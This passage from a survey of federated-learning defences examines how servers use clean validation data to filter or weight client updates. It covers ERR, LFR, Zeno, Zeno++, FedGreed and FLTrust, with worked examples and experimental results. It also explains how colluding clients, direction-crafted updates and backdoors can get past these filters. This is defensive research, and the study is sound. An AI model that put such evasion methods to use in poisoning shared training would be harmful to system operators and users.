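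A client's impact also depends on which other clients are in the average. Client 5 looks useful partly because its 0 in the first parameter dilutes the attackers' −4. If clients 6 and 7 were absent, including client 5 would raise the loss by 0.07, more than including any other client would, and LFR would drop it along with client 3. A server that prepares for two attackers therefore discards two honest updates in every round without an attack.

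### How ERR and LFR performed

Fang and colleagues tested these defences with logistic regression on MNIST in their standard setting of 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious and had partial knowledge. The server used 100 randomly chosen test images as its validation dataset. The table gives error rates.

| Rule | Attack designed for | Rule alone | With ERR | With LFR | With Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
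| Krum | no attack | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Krum | trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean | no attack | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | no attack | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
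| Median | trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

LFR completely undoes the attack designed for the trimmed mean, reducing the error from 0.23 to 0.12, but ERR hardly helps. With 100 validation images, the error rate can change only in steps of 0.01, and one client in a hundred will seldom change an answer, so ERR probably cannot distinguish most clients. The loss, which LFR uses, depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answers, so it is sensitive to much smaller changes.

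Under the attack designed for it, Krum still has a high error of 0.58 after LFR, probably because LFR leaves out only one client at a time while 20 attackers send nearly identical models. If the server leaves out the model that Krum selected, Krum selects another attacker's nearly identical model and the loss barely changes. Leaving out any other client usually changes nothing. The impacts are therefore all close to zero, and LFR drops 20 clients largely by chance.

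In some cases the defence increases the error. With LFR, the trimmed mean's error under the Krum attack rises from 0.15 to 0.18, and the median's from 0.17 to 0.20. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the removal of honest clients. These increases are small, given that the undefended error rates differ by up to 0.02 from those in the transfer experiment, which has the same set-up. With ERR, the median's error rises from 0.19 to 0.25, which is harder to attribute to such variation.

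When there was no attack, none of the defences raised the error, although each discarded at least 20 honest updates per round. But Fang and colleagues warn that the global model will adapt more slowly to new kinds of data, because the first clients with such data may look malicious.

### Zeno: scoring each update alone

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno*, score each update by itself, so an attacker's accomplices cannot hide its effect. If L is the average loss on a small batch of validation examples, the score of client i is

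score(i) = L(w) − L(w + α·g_i) − ρ·‖g_i‖²

The first two terms give the decrease in loss from applying only that update. The last term, in which ρ is a small positive constant, penalises long updates, since a bad update does less harm if it is short. The server sorts the clients by score, drops the b lowest and averages the other n − b. The value of b must be at least the number of attackers, but it may be more than half of n, and the proof requires only one honest client. The server draws the batch after the updates have arrived, so attackers cannot fit their updates to it.

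The server may still include a malicious update in the average, but only if the update scores well. If there are at most b attackers, the server keeps no more updates than there are honest clients. The best score it keeps is at least as high as the best honest score, the second-best is at least as high as the second-best honest score, and so on. Any malicious update in the average is therefore roughly as useful as an honest one, as measured on the validation batch.

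In the convergence theorem, the error that remains after many rounds is proportional to the variance of the honest gradients, multiplied by

(b − f + 1)(n − f) / (n − b)²

If b equals f, this factor is 1/(n − f), the same as for averaging all the honest gradients. In theory, overestimating b increases it sharply. With 20 clients and 8 attackers, the factor is 0.08 for b = 8 and 0.94 for b = 12. These are upper limits, and Xie and colleagues report that Zeno was not very sensitive to b in practice.

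The experiments with Zeno used 20 clients, CIFAR-10 and a validation batch of just four images. Malicious clients either flipped their labels or reversed the sign of their gradients. With 12 malicious clients, Zeno converged in every test, while the mean, the median and Krum did not. These attacks are fairly mild, however. With eight malicious clients, even the plain mean did well, because the malicious gradients were of ordinary size and the honest clients' gradients outweighed them.

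The theorem also assumes that the validation loss equals, on average, the loss over all clients' data. In the non-IID experiment, Xie and colleagues met this condition by giving the server the entire training set. They had in mind volunteer computing, where a coordinator hands out pieces of its own data, but a federated server does not have access to the full training set.

For the example, the next table gives the decrease in loss from each update alone, with α = 1 and no length penalty. The validation data in the last column contain nothing like client 5's records, so the loss on that data is lowest at (2, 0) instead of (2, 1).

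| Client | Loss decrease, optimum (2, 1) | Loss decrease, optimum (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 and 7 | −16.00 | −16.00 |

Client 5's update is unchanged but now looks harmful. With b = 2, Zeno would still keep it because clients 6 and 7 score far lower. But if both attackers sent (−0.2, 0), they would each score −0.42, and Zeno would drop client 5 and only one attacker, giving an aggregate of (0.76, 0.06). Training would continue in roughly the right direction, but with almost none of the change that only client 5's data support.

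### Zeno++: accepting updates as they arrive

Zeno needs all the updates before it can rank them. In asynchronous training, the server changes the model as soon as any client responds, so there is nothing to rank an update against, and one attacker may send many updates in a row. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. The server computes the gradient of its validation loss and reverses it to obtain v, which points towards lower loss. It then handles each incoming update g as follows:

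1. Rescale g to the length of v.
2. Compute α⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖², where ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product. This is a linear approximation to Zeno's score.
3. If the result is at least −αε, where ε is a tolerance set in advance, apply the update. Otherwise discard it.
4. Recompute v in the background from time to time.

Because step 1 gives g and v the same length, the condition in step 3 reduces to

cosine similarity of g and v ≥ ρ/α − ε/‖v‖²

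Zeno++ therefore tests only the direction of an update. In the example, v is (2, 1) when the validation optimum is (2, 1), and client 5's update has a similarity of 0.45 to v. When the optimum moves to (2, 0), the similarity falls to zero, and the tolerance determines whether the server accepts the update. Zeno++ is close to trust bootstrapping, in which the server also compares directions but turns the result into a weight.

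The convergence proof holds for any number of attackers, however late honest updates arrive, and even if the server doesn't know who sent an update. It does require a limit on the age of the validation gradient v. The remaining error grows with the square of that age and with the gap between v and the true gradient.

A fixed threshold is hard to choose. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that accepts any update within 90 degrees of the server's direction of descent. The server also trained the model on its own data after each aggregation. With one setting of this extra training, accuracy on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, was 68% with the filter and 86% without it, even though there were no attackers. The server's training had moved the model to a point where the filter rejected every honest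 update, so learning stopped. A filter that ranks the clients and drops a fixed share cannot stall this way, because it always accepts some updates.

### FedGreed: letting the loss decide how many to keep

ERR, LFR and Zeno all need an estimate of the number of attackers. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, let the server decide each round how many clients to include:

1. Measure the loss of each client's model on the server's data, and sort the models from lowest to highest loss.
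2. Start with the best model.
3. Average in the next model on the list. If the loss falls, keep the new average and repeat this step. If it does not, stop and return the previous average.

In the example, with the optimum back at (2, 1), clients 2 and 4 tie for the lowest loss at 0.82. Their average, (1.1, 0.1), has a loss of 0.81. Adding client 1 would raise this to 0.87, so FedGreed stops at two clients. The result has a lower validation loss than the honest mean, whose loss is 0.99, but it uses only two of the five honest updates and leaves out client 5. FedGreed fits the model to the server's data more closely than Zeno does, which is an advantage only if those data represent the clients' data.

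The argument for robustness is that, if at least one client is honest, the best model on the list performs at least as well on the server's data as that client's model, no matter who sent the best one. Later steps can only improve on this. Kritharakis and colleagues claim that this property implies a bound on the error, but they omit the theorem and its proof.

FedGreed was tested with ten clients, and three, five or eight of them became malicious after the tenth of 50 rounds. Attackers either flipped labels or added random noise to their updates. The server used half of each dataset's test images as validation data (5,000 labelled images for CIFAR-10), and accuracy was measured on the other half. Having so much well-matched validation data favours FedGreed. The table gives the average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, in per cent, from the start of the attack. With strong skew, most clients hold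 images of only a few kinds of clothing.

| Attack and data | Rule | 3 attackers | 5 attackers | 8 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, mild skew | FedGreed | 87 | 87 | 83 |
| | Multi-Krum | 73 | 54 | 1 |
| | Median | 82 | 45 | 2 |
| Flipped labels, strong skew | FedGreed | 78 | 72 | 52 |
| | Multi-Krum | 60 | 44 | 11 |
| | Median | 73 | 52 | 6 |
| Noise, mild skew | FedGreed | 88 | 87 | 84 |
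| | Multi-Krum | 88 | 87 | 10 |
| | Median | 82 | 12 | 10 |
| Noise, strong skew | FedGreed | 19 | 12 | 11 |
| | Multi-Krum | 80 | 72 | 10 |
| | Median | 65 | 17 | 10 |

FedGreed does best in the first three groups and still works when eight of ten clients are malicious, where any rule that relies on an honest majority must fail. Without an attack, its accuracy is within about a percentage point of plain averaging. But in the last group its accuracy collapses even with three attackers, while Multi-Krum reaches 80%.

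Kritharakis and colleagues explain that, under strong skew, an honest client's model may do so poorly on the server's data that a noisy one looks just as good. Their results for Krum, which returns a single client's model, support this. With strong skew and no attack, Krum's accuracy was about 20%, while averaging all the clients' models gave 82%. Averaging can therefore produce a useful model from ones that are nearly useless individually, but a rule that scores each client separately cannot detect this. FedGreed is particularly vulnerable because it starts with a single model and may stop there. Multi-Krum had an advantage here because the server supplied the exact number of attackers.

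None of the attackers in these experiments worked together or aimed at FedGreed itself.

### Adding a robust average and training on the server

Mai and colleagues combine a loss-based filter with other protections. Each round, the server scores the updates almost as in Zeno++, but without rescaling them, and drops the worse half. It takes the geometric median of the rest and limits the length of the result. Then it trains the model for ten short steps on its own data. The filter and the median complement each other. If 12 of 20 sampled clients are malicious, a perfect filter drops ten of them, and the median can tolerate the two attackers left among the remaining ten clients.

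The server's data were deliberately poor. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, it held 900 photographs from a different collection, STL-10. That collection has no pictures of frogs, which are one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. A model trained on these photographs alone reached about 22% accuracy. Half the attackers flipped labels, and the other half reversed their updates and multiplied them by up to ten. The table gives accuracy in per cent for moderately skewed data.

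| What the server does | No attackers | 30% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median only | 74 | 66 | 9 |
| With loss filter | 72 | 57 | 10 |
| With server training | 74 | 65 | 10 |
| With both | 72 | 70 | 53 |

Only the combination works when most clients are malicious. With 30% malicious clients, adding the filter alone lowers accuracy by about ten points. Mai and colleagues suggest that the geometric median could already handle that many attackers, so the filter mainly removes honest updates the median could have used. The results also suggest that validation data need not closely match the clients' data, provided the server does not rely on the filter alone.

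When they replaced the geometric median with a plain average and left out the server's training, accuracy with 30% malicious clients fell to 11 or 12%. They describe this version as similar to Zeno++, but the result is weak evidence about Zeno++ itself, because Zeno++ rescales every update. Rescaling would have removed the advantage the attackers gained by multiplying their updates by ten.

### Backdoors and other harm that clean examples do not show

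The server's clean validation examples do not contain a backdoor's trigger, so a malicious update can lower the validation loss as much as an honest one and still plant the backdoor.

Suppose the model in the example had a third parameter that matters only when the trigger appears. An attacker could send (1.0, 0.2, 5), which matches client 2's update in the first two parameters. With the optimum at (2, 1), both updates reduce the validation loss by 1.68. Zeno's length penalty lowers the attacker's score by only 0.013 at the ρ of 0.0005 that Xie and colleagues used, so the update still ranks above client 1's. A much larger ρ would reject it, but would also make the rule less sensitive to the loss. Validation on clean data can still detect a backdoor that damages ordinary accuracy.

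The server can't add triggered examples to its validation dataset because the attacker keeps the trigger secret. Hidden harms that the server can name in advance, such as unequal treatment of groups, are easier to test for. A malicious client can swap the recorded gender in its training data so that the model treats men and women differently, and overall accuracy may not reveal this. In *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the server measures how each client's model treats such groups on clean data, for instance how often qualified people in each group receive a positive prediction. The server combines this measurement with the model's deviation from a reference model that it trains itself, and averages only the updates that score well enough.

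### Cost of testing every update

ERR and LFR need n + 1 aggregations and n + 1 evaluations per round, then one more aggregation of the remaining clients. For plain averaging, the extra aggregations take little computation, since the server can subtract one update at a time from the total. With Krum, the server has to repeat the selection for every client it leaves out, although it can reuse the distances. With 100 clients and 100 validation examples, the server also has to compute 10,100 predictions per round. For this reason, Gong and colleagues doubt that the method is practical for large systems.

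Zeno also evaluates n + 1 models, but on far fewer examples. For 20 clients and a batch of four, it needs 84 predictions, while Krum needs 190 distances between pairs of clients. Xie and colleagues count about d operations for each prediction or distance, and conclude that Zeno needs less computation. This count somewhat favours Zeno, because an image model typically applies each weight at many positions in a picture, so a prediction takes more than d operations. But Zeno's computation grows linearly with the number of clients, while Krum's grows quadratically.

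FedGreed evaluates up to 2n − 1 models per round for n clients, so ten clients and 5,000 validation images could require 95,000 predictions. Zeno++ computes only one inner product per update, plus an occasional validation gradient, instead of evaluating each client's model.

### Predicting a client from its own history

FLDetector needs no labelled data, because the server compares each client's updates with predictions based on that client's earlier updates. To see why honest updates are predictable, suppose each honest client's loss is half the squared distance to its own best point, and it sends the step that leads there. At (0, 0), client 5 sends (0, 1), so its best point is (0, 1). If the model then moves to (0.80, 0.26), the client should next send (−0.80, 0.74). The server can predict this change even though client 5's data are unusual. An attacker that sends (−4, 0) again, regardless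 of where the model has moved, does not match the server's prediction.

But an attacker can be consistent too. It could choose a bad target, such as (−4, 0), and in every round send the exact step that leads there, which would make it as predictable as client 5. A client that trains normally on flipped labels does much the same thing without trying to be predictable. Mai and colleagues likewise suspect that consistency checks may fail against poisoned data, especially when the clients' data are non-IID, though they did not test this.

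*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) tested FLDetector and found that it often failed to identify malicious clients accurately. The paper attributes this to non-IID data, which make honest and malicious updates hard to tell apart. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often mistake honest clients for malicious ones, particularly when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together. Both papers propose rival methods, which gave the researchers a reason to look for FLDetector's weak points.

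*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026) describes a rule that tracks each client's loss over time instead of its updates. Each client reports its training loss along with its update, and the server computes the relative change in loss since the previous round. The server flags a client if its loss jumps by more than an upper threshold, or if the loss barely changes while still high, which may mean that the client is not training. It reduces a flagged client's weight for a fixed number of rounds, then restores it if nothing else looks wrong.

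On non-IID MNIST data, this rule reached 84% accuracy, against 41% for FedAvg. The experiment had only five clients, one attacker and 20 rounds, and it included no other robust rule. Bhaskar and colleagues say that the malicious client altered the loss it reported, but FedAvg ignores reported losses, so the client must also have sent harmful updates to reduce FedAvg's accuracy. A more careful attacker could send the same updates with a plausible loss, which the server could not verify.

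### LoMar

*LoMar* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2022) fits the prediction-based family poorly because it uses neither validation data nor a client's history. The server finds each update's k nearest neighbours and estimates the density of other updates around it. The server then divides the average density around the neighbours by the density around the update itself. A high ratio means the update lies in a sparser region than its neighbours, and the server drops the update if the ratio exceeds a threshold. The full rule does this separately for the parameters behind each output label and combines the results.

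LoMar looks for local outliers, so an update far from the majority can still pass if its neighbours are equally isolated, which colluders can arrange. In the seven-client example, the density ratio computed on whole updates, with two neighbours per client and a kernel width of 1, is 0.98 for clients 6 and 7 because each has the other as a close neighbour. Client 5 is honest but has no close neighbour, so its ratio is 1.67 and the server would drop it before either attacker.

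In a label-flipping test on Amazon data, LoMar reached 97.0% overall accuracy, while Krum combined with another defence reached 90.1%. The attackers changed only the training labels and did not try to place their updates close together.

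## Weighting updates by agreement with a trusted update

FLTrust weights each update by its agreement with the server's update, whereas Zeno++ only accepts or discards updates. An honest client that only partly agrees with the server can therefore still contribute under FLTrust. The server also scales every update to a set length, so an attacker can control only its direction.

### The five steps of FLTrust

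Before training starts, the operator collects a root dataset and makes sure that it contains no poisoned examples. *FLTrust* suggests hiring people to label a few digits, or asking employees for data, as Google did for Gboard. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The clients train on their own data as usual. Meanwhile the server trains a copy of the current model on the root dataset, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and obtains the server update g_0.
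2. For each client, the server computes the cosine similarity c_i between g_i and g_0.
3. It sets negative similarities to zero. The result is the client's trust score, TS_i = max(0, c_i).
4. It rescales each g_i to the length of g_0.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and applies the result to the model:

g = (TS_1·ḡ_1 + … + TS_n·ḡ_n) / (TS_1 + … + TS_n), where ḡ_i = (‖g_0‖/‖g_i‖)·g_i

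Step 3 blocks updates that point backwards, such as a gradient with its sign reversed, and step 4 keeps updates from dominating because of their length. Suppose g_0 is (1, 0) and client 6 in the seven-client example sends (10, −1000). This update is almost at right angles to g_0, so its trust score is only 0.01. Without rescaling, it would still lower the second parameter by about 2.5 because it is so long. With rescaling, it lowers the parameter by about 0.0025.

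Rescaling also lengthens short updates. According to the paper, short updates more often come from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the attackers' influence on the aggregate. FLTrust ignores the sizes of the clients' datasets, so a client gains nothing by claiming more data than it has, but an honest client with a lot of data loses the extra influence it would otherwise have.

The server update sets the reference direction and length but is not part of the average. If it were, it would always have a trust score of 1, even though it comes from a few examples that may not represent the clients' data.

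These steps have a simple geometric consequence. The inner product of the result with g_0 is

⟨g, g_0⟩ = ‖g_0‖² · (TS_1² + … + TS_n²) / (TS_1 + … + TS_n)

which is positive whenever at least one client has a positive trust score. The result therefore always forms an acute angle with the server update and is never longer than it, however many clients are malicious. But the robustness condition that Blanchard and colleagues introduced with Krum requires an acute angle with the true gradient, which the honest mean estimates, and FLTrust meets it only if g_0 is close enough to that mean.

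### The example with two different server updates

The next table gives the trust scores for the original seven updates, first with a root dataset that contains no records like client 5's, then with one that contains some. Both server updates have length 1.

| Client | Trust score, g_0 = (1, 0) | Trust score, g_0 = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
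| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | (0.99, 0.08) | (0.84, 0.22) |

The attackers get no weight with either server update. With the first, client 5 also gets no weight, and the second parameter rises by 0.08, compared with 0.26 under the honest mean. With the second server update, client 5 gets 15% of the total weight, not far below its 20% share of the honest mean, and the result is close to the honest mean of (0.80, 0.26).

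The server update also determines how far attackers can shift the result. Suppose clients 6 and 7 send (1, −1), which is at 45 degrees to the first server update. They each receive a trust score of 0.71, and the result becomes (0.92, −0.13), so the second parameter falls although no honest client lowers it. An angle of 45 degrees is the attackers' best choice here. At a wider angle, their updates would have a larger sideways component, but the lower trust score would more than cancel the gain. With the second server update, the same attack receives a trust score of only 0.14, and the result is (0.83, 0.16).

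### The original experiments

*FLTrust* reports tests on six datasets. Five come from four image collections already described. MNIST supplies two, one IID and one non-IID, and Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CH-MNIST (tissue images) supply one each. The sixth contains motion-sensor readings from the smartphones of 30 people, and the model has to recognise which of six activities, such as walking or sitting, the person is doing. This is the only dataset with a natural division among clients, since each person is one client. CH-MNIST has 40 clients and the other image datasets have 100 each.

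In the standard setting, 20% of the clients are malicious, and every client takes one training step per round. The root dataset contains 100 examples from the same distribution as the clients' combined data. Attackers using the methods of Fang and colleagues have full knowledge. In the scaled backdoor attack, each attacker adds triggered examples to its training data, trains, and multiplies its update by the number of clients. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, except in the last row, which gives the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

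| Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Flipped labels | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Designed for Krum | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Designed for trimmed mean | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Designed for FLTrust | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Scaled backdoor, success rate | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

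The Trim attack, designed for the trimmed mean, raises the trimmed mean's error to 0.72 and the median's to 0.75. FLTrust's error stays at 0.20, close to the 0.16 that FedAvg reaches without an attack. Its fidelity is also good, since without an attack it adds only 0.02 to FedAvg's error, while the median adds 0.09 and Krum adds 0.38.

Results on the other datasets are similar. Under the untargeted attacks, FLTrust's error is at most 0.04 higher than FedAvg's error without an attack, and the scaled backdoor succeeds on at most 3% of triggered examples. Varying the number of clients from 50 to 400 on MNIST makes little difference.

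FLTrust had a large advantage in these tests because the server held clean data for it but not for the rules it was compared with, although Krum and the trimmed mean were given the exact number of attackers. The comparison leaves out ERR, LFR and Zeno, which also use clean data. For ERR and LFR, the paper only cites the mixed results of Fang and colleagues. The experiments therefore show that 100 clean examples can help a great deal, but not that comparing directions is the best way to use them.

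It is less clear how many attackers FLTrust can withstand. On non-IID MNIST, it tolerated up to 90% malicious clients under the older attacks. For the attack designed against FLTrust, the paper also gives 90% on this dataset in one place, but only "over 40%" in its comparison of all six datasets. For the other five, it gives figures between 40% and somewhat over 60%. The lower figures are safer for planning.

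### What happens without each step

Five variants of FLTrust, each with one feature changed, show which steps matter. The table gives their error rates on non-IID MNIST.

| Variant | No attack | Trim attack | Scaled backdoor | Attack on FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Root data alone, no clients | 0.21 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Server update added to the average | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
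| Negative similarities kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Long updates shortened, short ones left | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The server does need its clients, because training on the root data alone gives an error of 0.21, while training with the clients gives about 0.06 even when 20% of them are attacking.

Keeping negative similarities can make the aggregate far too long or reverse its direction. In the example with g_0 = (1, 0), each attacker would have a weight of −1. A negative weight reverses the attacker's vector so that it points forwards, but it also reduces the sum of the weights, by which the server divides. With two attackers, that sum would fall from 3.97 to 1.97, and the result would be (3.01, 0.16), about three times too long. With four, the sum would be −0.03, and the first parameter would fall by about 290. Honest clients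 can cause the same problem, because an update from a small batch of examples may happen to point slightly away from g_0. This probably explains why the error is 0.28 even without an attack.

Rescaling matters mainly against the backdoor attack, whose updates are a hundred times too long. The other attacks do little more damage without rescaling. Lengthening the short updates makes almost no difference, so these results give little support to the argument that short updates tend to be honest.

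It is hard to explain why the variant that adds the server update to the average fails. The paper argues that giving full trust to an update from a small root dataset reduces the honest clients' share of the average. That could explain the error of 0.07 without an attack, but hardly the error of 0.94 under an attack, since adding g_0 to the average can only pull the result closer to g_0. The higher error may come from an effect that builds up over many rounds, or from a peculiarity of one run.

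### An attack designed for FLTrust

The adaptive attack follows the method of Fang and colleagues, which pushes the global model as far as possible against its expected direction. FLTrust's rescaling makes an update's length irrelevant, so each attacker only has to choose a vector of length 1. The attackers know everything, including the server update and every honest update, and proceed as follows:

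1. Start with the updates that the Trim attack would send, shortened to length 1.
2. Pick one attacker and change its update slightly in a random direction. Simulate FLTrust to see how much the damage grows or shrinks.
3. Move the update along that random direction, forwards if the damage grew and backwards if it shrank, and restore its length to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next attacker. Make ten passes over all the attackers.

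The random probes replace an exact gradient, which would take too much computation. FLTrust's error under this attack was 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on non-IID MNIST.

Those are exactly its errors under the ordinary Trim attack, and the two attacks also produce the same errors, to two decimal places, on the other four datasets. Because the search starts from the Trim attack, it apparently found almost nothing better. There may be nothing better to find, or the search may have been too weak, since each attacker tried only 100 random directions in a model with more than 100,000 parameters. The search did find much more damaging updates when the root dataset was heavily skewed towards one class. The paper acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist.

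### The theorem for any number of attackers

*FLTrust* also presents a theorem that bounds the distance between the trained model and the best one "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients". It assumes one training step per round and a strongly convex loss. It also assumes that the root dataset and every client's dataset come independently from the same distribution, which rules out non-IID data. If w* is the best model and w_t the model after t rounds, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

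‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖ + 12αΔ_1/ρ

where

ρ = 1 − ( √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ_2 + 2αL )

Δ_1 = σ_1 · √(2/|D_0|) · √(d·log 6 + log(3/δ))

μ and L are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, |D_0| is the number of root examples, σ_1 measures the noise in a single example's gradient at w*, and Δ_2 measures similar noise at other points. The first part of the bound is supposed to shrink from round to round, leaving only the second.

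The second part grows with the square root of d/|D_0|. For a model with 100,000 parameters and 100 root examples, Δ_1 is about 60 times σ_1. Reducing Δ_1 to σ_1 would take about 360,000 root examples, and a server with that much data would hardly need clients. The bound is therefore of little use for deep networks, whose loss is also not convex.

There is a more basic problem. The first part shrinks only if 1 − ρ is less than 1. The proof sets the learning rate α to μ/(2L²), which makes the term 2αL equal to μ/L. Even with perfect root data, so that Δ_2 is zero, this gives

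1 − ρ = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + μ/L

For μ/L = 0.5, the sum is 0.97 + 0.5 = 1.47. It exceeds 1 for every ratio, because the square root falls short of 1 by less than μ/L. Repeating the derivation with other learning rates always gives a sum of at least 1 + αL. The condition under which the theorem gives a limit therefore never holds.

Tighter algebra cannot prove the claim for every number of attackers, because it can fail when all the clients are malicious. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance to w*, and the root data gives a g_0 that points exactly at w*. The clients all send the same vector, at just under a right angle to g_0, so their trust scores are tiny but positive. The server divides by the sum of the scores, so their vector gets the full weight, and the model moves sideways by α times the length of g_0. With the proof's learning rate, which is 0.5 here, the distance to w* grows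 by almost 12% in every round.

The attack works because no other client has a nonzero trust score. An honest client with a score near 1 would outweigh many attackers with scores near 0.01, so the attackers would have to submit updates closer to g_0 to gain any influence. FLTrust needs no honest majority, but it needs some honest clients whose updates agree with the server's, and how many depends on how well they agree. The case for FLTrust rests on this geometry and on experiments rather than on the theorem.

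### A test on federated fine-tuning

In *Federated Art Chase* (October 2026), Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust on a model for which federated learning was only the last stage of training. They took a small image-recognition network that others had trained on photographs and fine-tuned it centrally on 40,000 sketches of ten kinds of object, such as stars, clouds and donuts. Ten clients with different mixtures of these objects then spent 50 rounds training only the last layer, which has 12,810 of the network's 970,762 parameters.

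This arrangement makes the root dataset easy to obtain, because the operator already has clean data from the central stage. The server kept 1,000 of those sketches, 100 of each kind.

To plant a backdoor, each attacker drew a small white pattern in the corner of 20% of its training sketches and labelled them as donuts. It then trained normally and did not enlarge its update. This test complements the original experiments, where attackers did enlarge their updates and rescaling alone removed most of the backdoor's effect. In the table, the attackers' weight is their share of the average, and success is the share of other sketches that the model classifies as donuts when the pattern is added. All figures are in per cent.

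| Malicious clients | Weight under FedAvg | Weight under FLTrust | Success under FedAvg | Success under FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1 | 26.6 | 31.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 of 10 | 100 | 100 | 54.7 | 50.2 |

FLTrust sharply reduced the backdoor's success, but it never excluded a client, because every trust score was positive in every round of every run. Honest clients' scores averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, and attackers' between 0.16 and 0.29. The attackers' scores stayed positive because most of their training data were clean, so their updates still agreed with the server's in most respects. Setting negative similarities to zero, the step that mattered most in the original experiments, therefore had no effect here.

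With three attackers, their weight fell by about half, but the backdoor's success rate fell by more than nine tenths. Perifanis and Pavlidis take this as a sign that rescaling also helps, because it stops a malicious update from entering at its full length. The larger drop may also be partly because success is not proportional to weight. Under FedAvg, attackers with 9.8% of the weight achieved almost nothing and attackers with 34.3% achieved a good deal, so halving their weight in that range could have a large effect by itself. When all ten clients attacked, the backdoor still reached 50% even though every update was rescaled, so limiting the length of updates evidently does little without honest clients to counteract the malicious ones.

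With five attackers, the backdoor's success rate under FLTrust was also still rising, from 3.0% to 4.0% in the last ten rounds. Longer training might have raised it considerably.

In a separate test, attackers relabelled all their circles as donuts. Three malicious clients, who together held 64% of the circles, caused FedAvg to misclassify 12.6% of circles as donuts. FLTrust reduced this to 0.8%, close to the 0.6% seen without an attack. Five malicious clients who held only 21% of the circles had no effect under either rule. For this kind of attack, the attackers' share of the relevant data can matter more than their number.

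When there was no attack, FLTrust caused no measurable loss of accuracy. It lengthened a 50-round run by about 6%, from 11.6 to 12.3 seconds, and required no extra work from the clients. The formula divides by zero if no client has a positive score. Perifanis and Pavlidis have the server apply g_0 itself in that case, though it never arose.

Each configuration ran only once, and none of the attackers adapted to FLTrust. The root sketches also came from the same source as the test sketches, which favours the defence.

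### Successors that change the comparison

FLTrust uses the server update to choose which clients to include, weight each client and set the length of their updates. Later rules keep the clean data but rely less on the server update or use it differently.

FLTG keeps the first of these uses and changes the second. According to Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, the server first drops every client whose similarity to g_0 is not positive, as in FLTrust. In each round, it then picks one of the clients as a new reference and gives the others more weight the smaller their angle to it. This is meant to reduce the bias that a small root dataset introduces when the clients' data are non-IID. But the filter still uses g_0, so in the example with g_0 = (1, 0), the server would drop client 5 before using the new reference.

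Xiao and colleagues propose a different remedy, BR-DRAG, which bends updates towards the server update instead of weighting them. The server rescales each update to the length of g_0 and replaces it with

v_i = (1 − λ_i)·ḡ_i + λ_i·g_0, where λ_i = c·(1 − c_i)

and c is a setting between 0 and 1. It then takes a plain average of all the v_i. With c = 0.5 and g_0 = (1, 0), client 5's update changes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), while the attackers' updates, which point exactly backwards, become copies of g_0. The average is (0.92, 0.12), which preserves a little more of client 5's contribution than FLTrust's (0.99, 0.08).

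The drawback is that BR-DRAG treats every update at right angles to g_0 the same way it treats client 5's. FLTrust would give an attacker's update of (0, −1) no weight, but under BR-DRAG that update would contribute (0.5, −0.5) and cancel client 5's effect on the second parameter.

BR-DRAG has a convergence theorem that does not require a convex loss or IID data but does assume that honest updates agree with g_0 on average. The theorem also ties c to the share of malicious clients in the round and to their average similarity to g_0, neither of which a server would know.

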